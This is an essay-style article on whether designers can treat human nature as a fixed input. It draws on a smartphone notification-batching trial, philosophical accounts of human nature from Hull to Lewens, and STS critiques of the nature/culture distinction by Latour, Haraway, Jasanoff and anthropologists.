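# Whether human nature can be treated as a fixed input for technology design

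## What it means to treat human nature as a design input

Designers of a technology make assumptions about its users, such as how far they can reach, how much they can remember and what they want. Many designers treat these traits as a *fixed input*, meaning that they first determine what people are like and then fit the product to them. Ergonomics, usability engineering and much of economics work the same way. Sociologists and historians of technology object that tools also change the people who use them, so the traits a designer takes as given may partly result from earlier designs. The dispute also involves philosophers, who disagree about whether human nature exists and whether it tells anyone how to live, and psychologists and economists, who have tried to measure how long people's wants stay the same.

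### A choice about notifications

The makers of a phone have to decide when it will show notifications. The phone can show each one as it arrives, hold them back and release them in batches, or show none and leave the owner to open each app and look. Immediate delivery suits someone who wants news at once and can easily return to a task. Batches are better for someone who loses more from being interrupted than from waiting, and showing none works only for people who do not worry about what they may be missing.

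*Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues, 2019) compared four notification schedules in a field experiment with 237 smartphone owners in India. Participants first used their phones as usual for a week. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to one schedule for two weeks, during which an app delivered their alerts as usual, once an hour, three times a day (at 9am, 3pm and 9pm) or never. Participants could still open any app whenever they liked. Every evening they answered questions about their day.

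The researchers assumed that people have limited attention, so even a brief switch between tasks takes effort. They also assumed that people have a "natural bias" for novel and variable rewards, which makes alerts at unpredictable moments hard to ignore, much as an occasional payout keeps a gambler at a slot machine. Participants who got their alerts in three batches a day reported less stress, better concentration and more productive days than those with ordinary alerts, and they unlocked their phones about a third less often. Hourly batches made almost no difference. Participants who got no alerts felt more anxious than those with ordinary alerts and paid no better attention. Fitz and colleagues link the anxiety to a fear of missing something. The two assumptions alone might lead a designer to silence all alerts, which would be a poor choice because people also want to stay reachable.

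These results are only suggestive. The treatment lasted two weeks, the researchers left out the 31% of participants who answered too few surveys, and they compared the groups on more than two dozen measures without correcting for multiple comparisons. Participants also could not change the app's settings. Fitz and colleagues suspect that this made silencing notifications worse than it had to be, because silencing them improved attention in an earlier study where people could switch them back on. Other evidence was still scarce when *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a paper in *Media Psychology*, examined the common advice to turn notifications off.

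### Constants and variables

A *design input* is something a designer takes as settled before choosing the features of a product or system. Engineers often use the phrase more narrowly. For medical devices, the US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) defined design input as the "physical and performance requirements" that form the basis of a device's design. A revised text, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026), took effect in February 2026. Under the earlier rules, manufacturers had to make sure that these requirements addressed "the needs of the user and patient", according to older FDA guidance quoted by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory affairs. By the time a patient's need reaches the engineers as a listed requirement, somebody has already decided which needs count and how to measure them, and the engineers treat the requirement as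 given.

In a design problem, a *constant* is something the designer takes as settled, and a *variable* is something the designer chooses or that changes as a result of the choice. If a human trait *t* is a constant, the designer looks for the design *d* that maximizes *W*(*d*, *t*), where *W* measures how well things turn out. If the trait changes with the design, *t* becomes *t*(*d*), and the designer compares designs by *W*(*d*, *t*(*d*)) instead.

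The two calculations can lead to different products. Suppose people check their phones every few minutes. If the designer holds that habit constant, immediate alerts look sensible, since people will look anyway. But if immediate alerts caused the habit, the designer should compare a frequent checker who gets immediate alerts with a calmer person who gets them in batches. The comparison is harder still when *t* is what people want and *W* measures how far they get it, because changing the design then also changes the standard for comparing designs.

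Whether a trait can be treated as constant depends on who is making the decision and what it covers. The developer of a single app can reasonably treat local customs about how fast to answer a message as settled, but a company that sets the default for every phone in a country cannot, because its default helps to shape those customs. The notification trial is closer to the single-app case, since Fitz and colleagues changed the phones of scattered individuals and left the expectations of everyone around them unchanged. Some of the anxiety they recorded may therefore reflect how other people's phones work. They propose that later trials cover whole teams or organisations.

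### Four claims inside "fixed input"

A designer who calls a human trait fixed may mean that it is *shared* (the same across people), *stable* (unchanging over the period that matters), *independent* (not altered by the design itself), or *authoritative* (something good design ought to serve). None of these claims implies another, because each is true of some traits for which the other three are false.

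If everyone who buys a new phone looks up at its unfamiliar alert sound during the first week, that reaction is shared. But it is not stable, since people get used to the sound, and it is not independent of the phone, since the phone's repetition of the sound wears the reaction out. Nobody has reason to want a phone that serves the reaction by making people look up as often as possible.

A habit of reaching for the phone on waking, by contrast, can be stable without being shared, independent or authoritative. Only some owners have it, they may have picked it up from years of overnight alerts, and many of them would gladly lose it. Yet it can last for as long as they own a phone. A researcher who measured the habit once a year would find no change and might well conclude that the phone had nothing to do with it. While the design that produced a trait stays in place, the trait's stability is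 poor evidence that it is independent of that design.

The loss of near vision in middle age is independent of design, since no choice of text size alters its course, but it lacks the other properties. It sets in at different ages and gets worse over the years someone uses a product. A designer who enlarges the text serves the reader's wish to read, which weak eyesight obstructs.

A pupil who uses an app to learn the piano has aims that differ from other pupils'. They change as she improves, partly because of what the app has taught her. The app should still serve these aims, and it would be worse if its maker ignored them.

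Arguments for designing around human nature often establish one of these claims and then rely on another. In 2005 the usability consultant Jakob Nielsen rechecked a sample of the 944 guidelines for user interfaces that the US Air Force had compiled in 1986, and he judged 70% of them still correct and relevant. His explanation, quoted in *Plus Ca Change* (2005), is that the guidelines depend on human behaviour, "which changes very slowly, if at all"; for example, people can remember only so many things. The guidelines' survival over two decades is decent evidence that the behaviour is stable. It is weaker evidence that the behaviour is independent of technology, because keyboards, menus and screens persisted over the same period and may have sustained some of it.

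Users also adapt, though less than one might hope. In a discussion of the book *Prioritizing Web Usability*, the programming blog Coding Horror gives a tally of usability problems. Of these, 58% were still an issue. Designers' restraint had resolved 21%, about twice the 11% resolved by users adapting, and better technology had resolved the other 10%.

Of the traits in the notification trial, limited attention has the strongest case for being shared, stable and independent. That does not give it authority over what phones are for. Designers have to work within the limit, as they do with the length of an arm, but serving it is not the phone's purpose. The urge to check is harder to classify. *Batching Notifications Can Improve Attention, Well-Being, and Productivity*, a post about the trial, says that people can learn patterns of behaviour that benefit the attention economy (the trade in users'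 time and attention) but harm themselves. By that description, the urge is partly a product of the phone, even if the underlying taste for variable rewards is older than phones.

People's sense of what is normal may also have changed. The four groups differed in how easily they could concentrate but reported feeling about equally distracted. Fitz and colleagues suggest that participants with the usual settings were so used to being distracted by alerts that they no longer noticed it. That is a guess, and a single survey question may have been too imprecise to detect a difference. But if the guess is right, a designer who asks people whether their phones distract them gets an answer that existing phones have already influenced.

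### Needs, capacities, preferences and values

Designers take several kinds of human traits as inputs. A *need* is something a person is worse off without, whether or not they want it, such as sleep. A *capacity* is something a person can do, together with its limits, such as holding a handful of items in memory. A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, which may show in what they choose, in what they say, or only after reflection. A *value* is a standard a person uses to judge options, including their own preferences. For example, someone who values patience may dislike their own preference for instant replies.

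Talk of *human nature* is mostly about the needs and capacities people have as human beings. Anyone who attributes a trait to human nature when many people lack it has to explain in what sense it belongs there, and philosophers and biologists give rival accounts of that. Even if everyone has a trait, designers may have no good reason to cater to it, since people share weaknesses as well as needs.

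*Human preferences* belong to individuals, and variety among them is much less of a problem because a designer can offer settings. The difficulty is deciding which expression of a preference to go by and telling whether a product created the preference it satisfies. If alerts make people want more alerts, a company can report a growing number of satisfied customers without having improved anyone's life.

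The notification trial shows how much different expressions of a preference can differ. Several weeks after it ended, Fitz and colleagues asked participants how many notifications they believed they received and how many they would like. People wanted about half as many as they believed they were getting, and they were getting far more than they believed, so a designer who halved the real number would still leave them with more than they said they wanted. Participants also reported not noticing the benefits that the daily surveys had recorded, yet they were interested in downloading an app of this kind.

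People's behaviour is no safer a guide to what they want than their words. The Center for Humane Technology's course *Foundations of Humane Technology* lists the belief that people really want whatever they engage with among its "problematic paradigms", because engagement often reflects exploited biases. That objection leaves open what designers should consult instead of clicks. The usual candidate is a person's reflective judgment, but few products give people time to reflect.

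### Two positions on people and tools

Much of the criticism of fixed inputs comes from *science and technology studies* (STS), the field that studies how science, technology and society shape one another. *What is STS?*, by Harvard's Program on Science, Technology and Society, traces the field to the years between the world wars and the early Cold War, when historians, sociologists and some scientists became interested in how scientific knowledge and technological systems relate to society. The best-known result was Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), which encouraged scholars to see scientific facts as products of investigations influenced by social conditions. Universities set up programmes in the field from around 1970. Technology became a central subject in the mid-1980s, after the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker showed how to study artefacts with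 existing methods for studying scientific knowledge. STS also stands for "science, technology and society". In Social Science Bites' *Sheila Jasanoff on Science and Technology Studies* (2022), Jasanoff, a Harvard professor and a pioneer of the field, accepts either reading and describes them as two phases of one field.

Designers who treat human nature or human preferences as a fixed input believe that people come to a technology with traits it did not create, and that good technology fits those traits. Scholars in science and technology studies (STS) reply that people and their tools shape each other, so there are no human traits independent of technology for designers to work around.

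## What "human nature" can mean after Darwin

Whether technology changes human nature depends on which traits belong to it. The traditional answer is *essentialism*, which Machery defines in *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008) as the view that human nature consists of the properties that are separately necessary and jointly sufficient for being human. Descartes proposed language, the capacity to express and understand an infinite number of sentences. Other philosophers and scientists have proposed reason, morality, humour and knowledge of death.

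If humans had an essence, every user would have it, and no product could remove it from someone who remained human. Kronfeldner (2018) points out in *Divide and Conquer* that essentialists have often added that this essence shows what a normal human being should be like. The four claims inside "fixed input" would then all be true of the same traits, so a designer who had established one could safely assume the rest.

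### Hull's argument against essences

In "On Human Nature" (1986), the philosopher of biology David Hull argued that species have no such essences. His argument has three premises:

1. Species are historical lineages. An organism belongs to one because of its ancestry, whatever its traits.
2. Variation within a species is normal.
3. Hardly any trait is both universal in a species and exclusive to it, and where one is, that is an accident that may not last.

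An essay in New Humanist says that belonging to a species, like belonging to the Royal Family, depends on ancestry rather than bodily features. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner adopts this criterion in her book *What's Left of Human Nature* (2018), where descent from other humans is necessary and sufficient for belonging to *Homo sapiens*. A child of human parents who lacks some typical human trait is therefore still human. In an interview with 3:16 AM, Kronfeldner also imagines a being that has every typical human trait but was assembled from chemicals. By this criterion, it does not belong to the species because it has no human ancestors.

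The premise about variation rules out a common defense of essences, which is to treat anyone who lacks a supposedly essential trait as defective. Organisms develop under different conditions, and a population without differences could not evolve. Biologists therefore expect humans to differ and have no standard human by which to judge others defective.

Traits proposed as both universal among humans and exclusive to them tend to fail one of the two conditions. All living humans have blood, but so do dogs, and although only humans write, many cannot. Hull conceded that a species might have such a trait for a while, though he called these cases "temporary, contingent and relatively rare". Even then, its members would not need the trait to belong to the species, because a later generation of humans that lost it would still descend from humans. The premise about lineages therefore matters more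 than any survey of traits, since discovering a universal human trait could not overturn it.

An essentialist might make the weaker claim that an animal is human if it has enough of the traits on some list, with no single trait required. Hull replied by pointing to the experience of phenetic taxonomists, who classified organisms by overall similarity. He said that biologists who look only at which traits occur together can divide the same organisms into species in indefinitely many ways.

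Elliott Sober made a related argument in 1980. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *What's Left of Human Nature* summarizes it as the claim that species lack the universal traits from which an essentialist would hope to predict every member's body and behaviour. This is more directly relevant to design than Hull's point about membership, because a chair designer doesn't need to know what makes the sitter human.

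Essentialism still has defenders. Devitt (2023) argues that species have partly intrinsic essences, so that both something inside organisms and their history make them members of their species. He replies at length to the argument from variation and treats essences as evolving rather than timeless. Kronfeldner nevertheless describes the rejection of traditional essentialism as the only significant consensus on human nature in the philosophy of science. Even if Devitt is right, an essence that evolves and allows individuals to vary is unlikely to give designers a list of traits they can expect in every user.

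### Traits that evolution made common

Edouard Machery accepts Hull's argument against essences but denies that it rules out human nature. On his *nomological* account, human nature consists of the properties that humans "tend to possess as a result of the evolution of their species". His examples include walking on two legs, fear of unexpected noises, care of children by both parents, and the ability to speak.

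In Machery's account, a trait must meet two conditions to be part of human nature: most people have it, and evolution explains why they do. It need not be universal. Children who never hear a language do not learn to speak, and damage to the brain's amygdala can leave someone without fear reactions. Nor must it be unique to humans, since many animals also startle at noises. The trait may be a useful adaptation, a by-product of one, or something that spread by chance, and it may disappear as the species evolves. Machery adds that there is nothing wrong with a person who lacks it.

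The most serious difficulty with the account is that it seems to include every trait people have in common, because evolution contributes to all of them. Everyone believes that water is wet, but forming that belief requires a sense of touch and a capacity for belief, both of which evolved. Machery replies that evolution can contribute to a trait without explaining it. Biologists give an *ultimate explanation* of a trait when they trace its evolutionary history, typically by showing that it modifies an older trait. Human shame probably modifies an emotion that the last common ancestors of humans and great apes already had. The belief that water is wet does not modify an earlier belief, because people learn it by touching water.

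Cultural practices are a harder case for this reply, since they too have histories and develop out of earlier versions. In *Reconceptualizing Human Nature*, a response to the Cambridge philosopher Tim Lewens, Machery (2012) narrows the test to deal with them. He admits only traits whose ultimate explanation appeals to organic evolution, whereas an ultimate explanation of people's knowledge of football rules would probably appeal to cultural evolution alone. He expects Lewens to call this restriction arbitrary, and his rather weak defence is that the behavioural sciences need it.

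The narrower test does not fully separate human nature from technology. Machery recognizes that some ultimate explanations combine organic and cultural evolution. If ancestral tools or customs changed which traits natural selection favored, a trait could pass his test even though human inventions helped produce it. He also allows that a trait with an evolutionary explanation may need social learning to develop, as speech does. If a trait belongs to human nature in Machery's sense, a designer can infer something about its past and how common it is, but not how it would respond to a new product.

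Lewens also objects to the condition that most people share the trait, because it excludes traits typical of only one sex. Ramsey (2012) agrees and doubts that the restriction makes the concept more useful to scientists. Machery answers that anyone who includes the distinctive traits of men and of women has no principled reason to exclude those of regional populations, or even of families, and would end up with a notion too inclusive to be useful. That may be a good reason for a theorist to stop at common traits, but it is a poor one for a designer, who may care more about the differences. For example, knowing how much people's heights vary helps someone choose the height of a kitchen counter far more than knowing that humans stand upright.

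### Development, surroundings included

Karola Stotz and Paul Griffiths think it is a mistake to look for human nature only inside people. In *A Developmental Systems Account of Human Nature* (2018), they begin with the everyday idea that an animal's nature shows itself in traits that are fixed (hard for the environment to change), typical of the species, and purposeful (there for a reason). A trait can have one of these properties without the others. Stotz and Griffiths compare the everyday idea to how hot an object feels. That feeling depends on temperature, quantity of heat and conductivity, so physicists stopped using it as a measure and studied the three quantities instead.

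The comparison helps to explain why designers might treat the four claims in "fixed input" as one. Stotz and Griffiths cite research by the psychologist Ilan Dar-Nimrod and colleagues, which found that when people attribute a trait to genes, they see it as less changeable, discount its other causes, and think of the people who have it as more alike. People who hear that a trait is natural are therefore likely to assume more about it than the evidence supports.

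Stotz and Griffiths propose that human nature is human development, together with the similarities and differences it produces. Development draws on genes and also on the *developmental niche*, the surroundings that each generation reliably passes to the next, including parental care, tools and languages. They write that trying to find an ant's real nature by removing the nest's influence on the egg would give a result that was "either dead or biologically meaningless". Human infants also depend heavily on their surroundings. Judging by their brain size relative to other primates, they ought to be born at about 18 months of age. Because they are born earlier, much of their brain growth happens among other people and their artefacts.

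The niche can make traits stable as well as varied. When surroundings stay the same across generations, development tends to turn out the same way. Some traits are also *canalised*, which means that development reaches the same result despite disturbances. When surroundings change, the same developmental system may produce a different kind of adult. A trait can therefore be part of human nature even if a change in the niche, which includes tools, would alter it. There are limits, because some kinds of adult could not develop in any surroundings.

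Kronfeldner, Neil Roughley and Georg Toepfer objected in 2014 that such a concept includes everything involved in human development and everything that results from it. They doubted that scientists could use it to describe or explain anything. Stotz and Griffiths reply that development is complicated and that an inclusive definition does not require anyone to study the whole system at once. Biologists investigate how two proteins interact without investigating every protein in the body. This is a good defence of a research programme, but it is less useful to a designer who wants to know which traits to hold constant, because being part of human nature no longer distinguishes one trait from another.

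In *Human Nature* (2023), the philosopher Grant Ramsey looks for relationships among traits and rejects sorting them into natural and other bins. As Stotz and Griffiths describe his method, he pairs an antecedent trait *A* with a consequent trait *C* and considers two quantities. The *pervasiveness* of *A*, *p*, is the proportion of possible human life histories that include it. The *robustness* of the link, *r*, is how strongly *A* goes with *C*. If *A* is reaching adulthood and *C* is the ability to read, narrowing *A* to reaching adulthood after ten years of school raises *r* but lowers *p*, because fewer lives include it.

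A designer could use a statement of this kind to work out which users are likely to have the trait. But Stotz and Griffiths cannot tell whether Ramsey means *r* to be a correlation or a measure of causation. A correlation is enough to predict what users can do, but a designer whose product will alter *A* needs to know whether *A* causes *C*.

### Three uses of one term

Kronfeldner thinks these disputes persist partly because people want different things from the term. Essentialists expected an essence to determine who is human, describe what humans are like and explain why they are like that. She argues that without essences, nothing can do all three. Ancestry can determine who is human, and a long list of typical features can describe what humans are like. Explaining those features requires many causes, and what people usually call "nature" in this sense is the part of those causes that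 each person inherits biologically.

Separating what is typical of humans from what is due to biology helps avoid the common mistake of assuming that biology explains whatever most people do. *Being Human is a Kaleidoscopic Affair* (Kronfeldner, 2024) lists walking on two legs, being social, burying the dead and using written language among typical human features, though nobody supposes that burial and writing are "due to nature". It is also a mistake to assume that a biologically inherited trait must be common, because a person may inherit one that few others have.

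Even the word "human" has to be defined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature* notes that it may refer to *Homo sapiens*, which split from its relatives an estimated 150,000 years ago, to older species of *Homo* as well, or only to the later populations that behaved as modern people do. Kronfeldner adds a purely social group, made up of everyone who can deal with one another rationally and morally. A trait that is nearly universal in one of these groups may be unusual in another.

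The list of typical human features also has no built-in order of importance. Some researchers emphasize rationality, others morality or the opposable thumb. Kronfeldner argues that science gives no objective reason to prefer one, since importance depends on the question being asked. A designer who builds a product around a single human trait has therefore chosen which trait to emphasize, however well established that trait is.

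She suspects that people often use the word "nature" to hide choices of this sort. The ancient Greek text *On the Sacred Disease* insisted that an illness resembling epilepsy had a natural cause, against healers who blamed the gods. Calling the disease natural claimed authority over it for physicians, who then had only sketchy explanations. An expert who attributes a user's habit to human nature may likewise be claiming authority over the question rather than reporting a finding.

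Stotz and Griffiths object to letting each science keep its own concept of human nature. They accept that arrangement for a laboratory term such as "gene", but people use "human nature" in public arguments with wide consequences. If each science keeps its own concept, someone with a simple picture from evolutionary biology can ignore research on the environments in which people develop. Kronfeldner proposes integrating the different perspectives and making speakers state which sense they intend, though she would prefer them to stop using the term. Speakers will probably not take such care, since psychologists have found that people readily infer that natural traits are fixed.

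### Doing without the term

Lewens (2024) also prefers to drop the concept of human nature. In *Matteo Mameli's Why Human Nature Matters and Marco J Nathan's The Quest*, a review of two books that defend the concept, he concludes that sceptics have not yet lost the argument. Among other complaints, he objects to the idea, which Machery once endorsed, that an account of human nature resembles a bird's entry in a field guide. Field guides list what is easy to see and what distinguishes one species from another. They would leave out the ability to learn from others, because it is hard to observe and many animals have it to some degree, even though it has had an enormous effect on human life. Machery had already conceded that the comparison has limited value.

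Nathan maintains that debates about enhancing human beings cannot start without some idea of human nature. Lewens answers that people can ask instead about a particular trait, such as attention span or empathy, and about whose trait would change and how. Editing the genomes of the next generation, improving children's television and offering tax incentives to companies that put less sugar in drinks would all alter people, but they raise very different problems. Asking whether we should modify human nature hides those differences. A product team can likewise ask how long commuters attend to a screen on a moving train without settling what attention is by nature.

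Mameli has a better case for keeping the concept. He argues that people need a way to use knowledge of what humans are like when deciding how to live, and that talk of human nature has long served this purpose. He defines human nature loosely as all the important traits and differences of human beings, where importance depends on scientific or political projects. Lewens agrees that the purpose matters but thinks "the human condition" would serve it better. That phrase makes it easier to include social and technological relations, and it suggests the changeable features of a population rather than something inside each person.

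The disagreement is narrower than the word "sceptic" implies. Even Lewens finds it hard to say what would be wrong with a rough notion of human nature as what most humans are like, most of the time. He objects mainly to what else people infer from the label "human nature", and a designer can describe common traits without using that label.

### Walking, reading and wanting approval

*Walking upright* is the easiest of the three traits to place. Machery and Kronfeldner both use it as an example, and Stotz and Griffiths can count it as a typical outcome of development. It would not qualify as an essence, since infants and some disabled people do not walk and birds do. It also has a social history. Stotz and Griffiths quote the anthropologist Wenda Trevathan's argument that large brains could evolve in a two-legged animal only if parents gave helpless infants more care. An architect can reasonably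 expect most visitors to walk, but would be wrong to conclude that a building with stairs and no ramp suits human beings. On Lewens's approach, the architect would simply ask who is going to use the building.

The accounts treat reading differently. Reading falls outside human nature by the test that Machery applies to football rules, and it would stay outside even if every adult on Earth could read. The eyesight and capacity for language that it relies on fall inside. Kronfeldner counts written language among the typical features of human life but denies that biological inheritance explains it. For Stotz and Griffiths, reading is one of the things human development can produce. *Human nature and cognitive-developmental niche construction* (Stotz, 2010) had described the most distinctive thing about humans as their plastic brains in surroundings that earlier generations built up. Writing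 may be too recent to belong to the human developmental system itself, because Stotz and Griffiths include a resource only if there is an evolutionary explanation of how development came to interact with it.

The dispute over whether reading is natural is little help to a designer, whatever learning to read does to the brain. Someone who makes road signs in a country where nearly everyone goes to school can treat the ability to read as given, but someone who writes a first reading book cannot, because the book is meant to change that ability.

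*Wanting the approval of others* is harder, partly because the phrase covers so much. Machery's remarks about shame suggest that some concern for other people's opinions has a long evolutionary history. Kronfeldner lists being social as a typical feature and notes that people can call it typical without claiming that biology explains it. Stotz and Griffiths would look at how children come to want approval, and from whom.

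Machery separates the capacity to form beliefs, which has an evolutionary explanation, from the belief that water is wet, which does not. General and specific wants can be separated in a similar way. A toddler who looks to a parent for a smile and a teenager who checks how many people have liked a photograph both want approval. Evolution may explain why people care what others think of them, but it cannot by itself explain a desire for likes, which did not exist before products counted them. A company that defends its like counter by appealing to human nature has evidence, at most, about the general want for approval, while the counter caters to the desire for likes, which the company may have helped to create.

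| Account | What a designer could take from it | Which of the four claims it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Essentialism | A list of traits that every user must have | All four, if it were true; Hull's argument leaves nothing on the list |
| Machery | A list of common traits that have an evolutionary explanation | Shared, by most people; some reason to expect the trait to remain common for generations, though individuals may change; neither independent nor authoritative |
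| Stotz and Griffiths | Knowledge of the conditions under which a trait develops, and of what might alter it | Shared, for some traits; stable where development resists disturbance or surroundings stay the same; independent only where evidence on a particular trait shows it; not authoritative |
| Kronfeldner | A check on whether a statement about human nature classifies, describes or explains | Shared, for typical features; the other three do not follow |
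| Lewens | Questions about a particular trait, the people who have it and the means of changing it | None in advance; each needs its own evidence |

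## The challenge from science and technology studies to the nature/culture distinction

Machery leaves knowledge of football rules out of human nature because that knowledge has a cultural history, and Kronfeldner separates what people inherit biologically from what is merely typical of them. Both rely on the *nature/culture distinction*, which divides what is given without human making from what people make, learn or agree on. A designer who treats human nature as a fixed input also relies on it, by taking the user as given and the product as made. Many scholars in science and technology studies (STS), along with some anthropologists, think this distinction is misleading or false. If they are right, there may be no given human nature to design around.

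### Latour on separating and mixing

The French philosopher and sociologist Bruno Latour made the best-known attack on the distinction in *We Have Never Been Modern* (1993). He argues that people who consider themselves modern do two things at once. In *purification*, they sort the world into humans and nonhumans, leaving humans to politics and the social sciences and nonhumans to the natural sciences. In *translation*, they join humans and nonhumans in new combinations, which he calls *hybrids*.

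One of his examples is a newspaper article about the hole in the ozone layer. It begins with measurements taken above the Antarctic, then moves on to heads of state and companies such as Monsanto, which are changing their assembly lines to replace chlorofluorocarbons, the gases then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Some meteorologists suspect the hole is part of a natural cycle, so the companies and governments hesitate. The article ends with ecologists and poorer countries, who bring up treaties, future generations and the right to development.

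Someone engaged in purification would assign the reaction between the gases and ozone to chemists, the factories to economists and the treaties to political scientists. Each group would miss part of the explanation. The gases reached the upper atmosphere because people wanted cold food and spray cans, and governments considered restricting those products because the gases reacted with ozone. Latour says such things are both human, because they are our work, and natural, because they are not our doing.

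Drawing on the historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer, Latour traces the separation of nature from culture to a quarrel in seventeenth-century England between Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes. Boyle had a pump that drew the air out of a glass vessel. It leaked, technicians had to work it by hand, and gentlemen of good standing watched and testified to what they saw. Boyle nevertheless held that the resulting facts would stand whatever happened in politics or religion. Hobbes described the state as an artificial creature that citizens create by agreement. Latour adds that such a state lasts only because it also commands goods, weapons and inventions. In his reading, the two men jointly invented an arrangement in which scientists speak for things and politicians speak for people, although Boyle's facts and Hobbes's state each depended on both people and things.

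Latour compares this arrangement to a constitution. Its main rules are:

1. People construct nature in the laboratory but treat it as if they had not.
2. People do not construct society by themselves, because things hold it together, but they treat it as if they did.
3. Nature and society must remain completely separate, and so must purification and translation.

A fourth rule keeps God out of both nature and society while leaving him available to each person's conscience.

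Latour argues that insisting on this separation leads people to produce more hybrids. People who believe that the natural and social orders form a single whole cannot change one without changing the other, so they treat every new mixture with caution. He attributes this attitude to the societies that modern people call premodern. People who believe in two separate orders have less reason for caution, because they can introduce a new gas as a piece of chemistry and leave its social consequences for later. Hybrids such as frozen embryos, data banks and psychotropic drugs accumulate until there are too many to sort, and the separation is no longer believable. Latour's title refers to his claim that modern people kept nature and society apart officially but never in practice.

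He offers little evidence for this explanation. He calls his hypothesis too crude, and he leaves out empirical case studies to keep the essay speculative. A proper test would compare societies that separated nature from society to different degrees but had similar wealth, trade and energy sources, since differences in any of these might also explain why some societies produce more inventions. The ozone example supports the more modest claim that explanations of some problems are incomplete if they leave out either the chemistry or the politics.

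In an obituary of Latour, Maniglier (2023) interprets "we have never been modern" to mean that it was never necessary to become modern, though he concedes that Latour may not have put it that way. Modernisation did happen, but Maniglier considers the claim that it was simply a response to the intrinsic needs of the human soul to be propaganda. Companies make a smaller version of this claim when they say that a product exists because people need it. To support it, they would need evidence, which sales figures cannot provide, that the need existed before the product or would exist without it.

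### Haraway's cyborg

A *cyborg* is a being that combines an organism with a machine. In *A Cyborg Manifesto*, the American feminist theorist and historian of science Donna Haraway used the figure to argue that three boundaries had broken down by the late twentieth century: between humans and animals, between organisms and machines, and between the physical and the non-physical. She finds no convincing separation between humans and other species in language, tool use, social behaviour or mental events. For the boundary between organisms and machines, she points to modern medicine, which she describes as full of couplings between the two.

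Haraway's point about animals resembles Hull's argument that hardly any trait is both universal among humans and exclusive to them. It counts against a sharp line between humans and other animals, but it does not show that the differences are small, since people can be unsure where a hill begins and still see that its top is higher than the valley. Haraway treats biological determinism as only one position on what the breakdown of that line means, and says there is plenty of room to contest it. Her view is more careful than the later slogan that people have always been cyborgs, which some critics use against calls for humane technology.

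A patient with a pacemaker is a cyborg in the ordinary sense of the word. There may be no good way to say where the patient ends and the device begins. The engineers who designed the pacemaker still had to learn how much current makes heart muscle contract and accept whatever figure they found. A designer can therefore treat some facts about people as settled without drawing a boundary between people and machines.

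### Jasanoff's co-production

Jasanoff (2004), in *States of Knowledge*, defines *co-production* as the proposition that the ways people know and represent the world are inseparable from the ways they choose to live in it. Scientific knowledge depends on social institutions, and those institutions depend on knowledge and technology. In *Co-production*, on her website, she describes modern societies as simultaneously forming their understanding of how things are and how they ought to be.

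Charis Thompson's chapter of the book gives the example of the African elephant, which went from being "endangered" to being "manageable" in international negotiations. African countries argued that people could both hunt and protect elephants, with different arrangements in different regions. Thompson denies that the change came from biologists establishing new facts about elephants. In making their case, the countries also developed a shared African position, so a political identity took shape along with the animal's classification.

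The negotiations changed how officials classified elephants and what people were allowed to do to them, which no doubt affected how many elephants there were. But they did not change the length of an elephant's pregnancy, which anyone setting a hunting quota would have had to take as given. Jasanoff could accept this, because she doesn't want to give priority to either nature or society. She objects to the phrase "social construction" partly because it implies that social causes come first.

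Jasanoff also criticises earlier work in STS. When scholars explained how a scientific or technical controversy ended, they often treated society as a set of interest groups whose preferences had formed outside the controversy. She argues that interests have a history too, which scholars should investigate. Product teams make the assumption she criticises when they begin by listing what each group of customers wants. The list may be accurate when they write it, but the products already on sale may have partly shaped what customers want.

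Co-production cannot be used to measure how much technology has changed human traits. Jasanoff calls it an idiom, a way of interpreting complex events, and denies that it is a full theory with laws and predictions. She says it calls for illustration rather than proof. Illustrations can give researchers reason to look for influence in both directions, but they cannot even establish that a particular trait changed. Jasanoff also observes that even in times of rapid technical change, people's daily lives feel more continuous than disrupted.

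### Peoples who divide the world differently

Anthropologists have found peoples who do not divide the world into nature and culture. The division therefore lacks the universality that might have suggested it reflects something about the world, or at least about human minds.

The Hagen people of the Papua New Guinea highlands contrast *mbo*, planted and domestic things, with *rømi*, wild things. In a 1980 essay, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern argued that translating these words as "culture" and "nature" adds ideas that the Hagen people do not hold. English speakers often imagine culture gradually gaining control of nature, as when farmers clear a forest. The Hagen people distinguish gardens from forests, but they do not think of the domestic as gradually conquering the wild.

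The Achuar of the Amazon divide the world by whether people can communicate with a thing, not by who made it. The anthropologist Philippe Descola, quoted by Latour, reports that they include many animals, plants and spirits in the same social world as humans, because these beings have souls and can communicate. A far smaller part of the world remains foreign to humans. It contains most insects and fish, poultry and numerous plants, which lack souls, and the stars, which have souls but are too far away to hear anyone.

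Descola later compared peoples by asking whether they think nonhumans resemble humans in their inner lives, in their bodies, in both or in neither. People in the modern West think that bodies are alike, since all are made of the same matter, but that only humans have a full inner life. Peoples Descola calls animists, including the Achuar, think that inner lives are alike and bodies differ. The division between nature and culture is therefore one of four possible views.

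This evidence depends on ethnographers' interpretations of what people say and do, and members of a people may disagree with each other. Still, Strathern and Descola need only one well-documented people without the nature/culture distinction to show that it isn't universal. Latour objects that anthropologists have usually described what other peoples believe about nature while assuming that Western science gives access to nature itself. He wants them to study laboratories the same way they study villages.

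The anthropologist Tim Ingold also argues that the modern Western concept of technology depends on a division between society and nature. In this way of thinking, society is an association of rational beings, nature is the external world they observe, and technology is how they use their knowledge of that world for society's benefit. Calling something technology therefore implies that human reason is master of nature. Ingold thinks this misdescribes hunters and gatherers, whose tools depend on personal skill and who often deal with animals as partners. On his view, people who ask what technology does to human nature have already assumed the separation they seem to be investigating. However, some questions about how tools affect people can be asked without the terms "technology" or "human nature", such as how years of practice with a bow change an archer's shoulders.

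### Three theses

These writers do not all make the same claim. Their work contains at least three:

1. Different peoples draw the boundary between the given and the made in different places, and some do not draw it at all.
2. Nature and human traits cause changes in technology and society, which cause changes in nature and human traits.
3. Nature and culture are not two domains.

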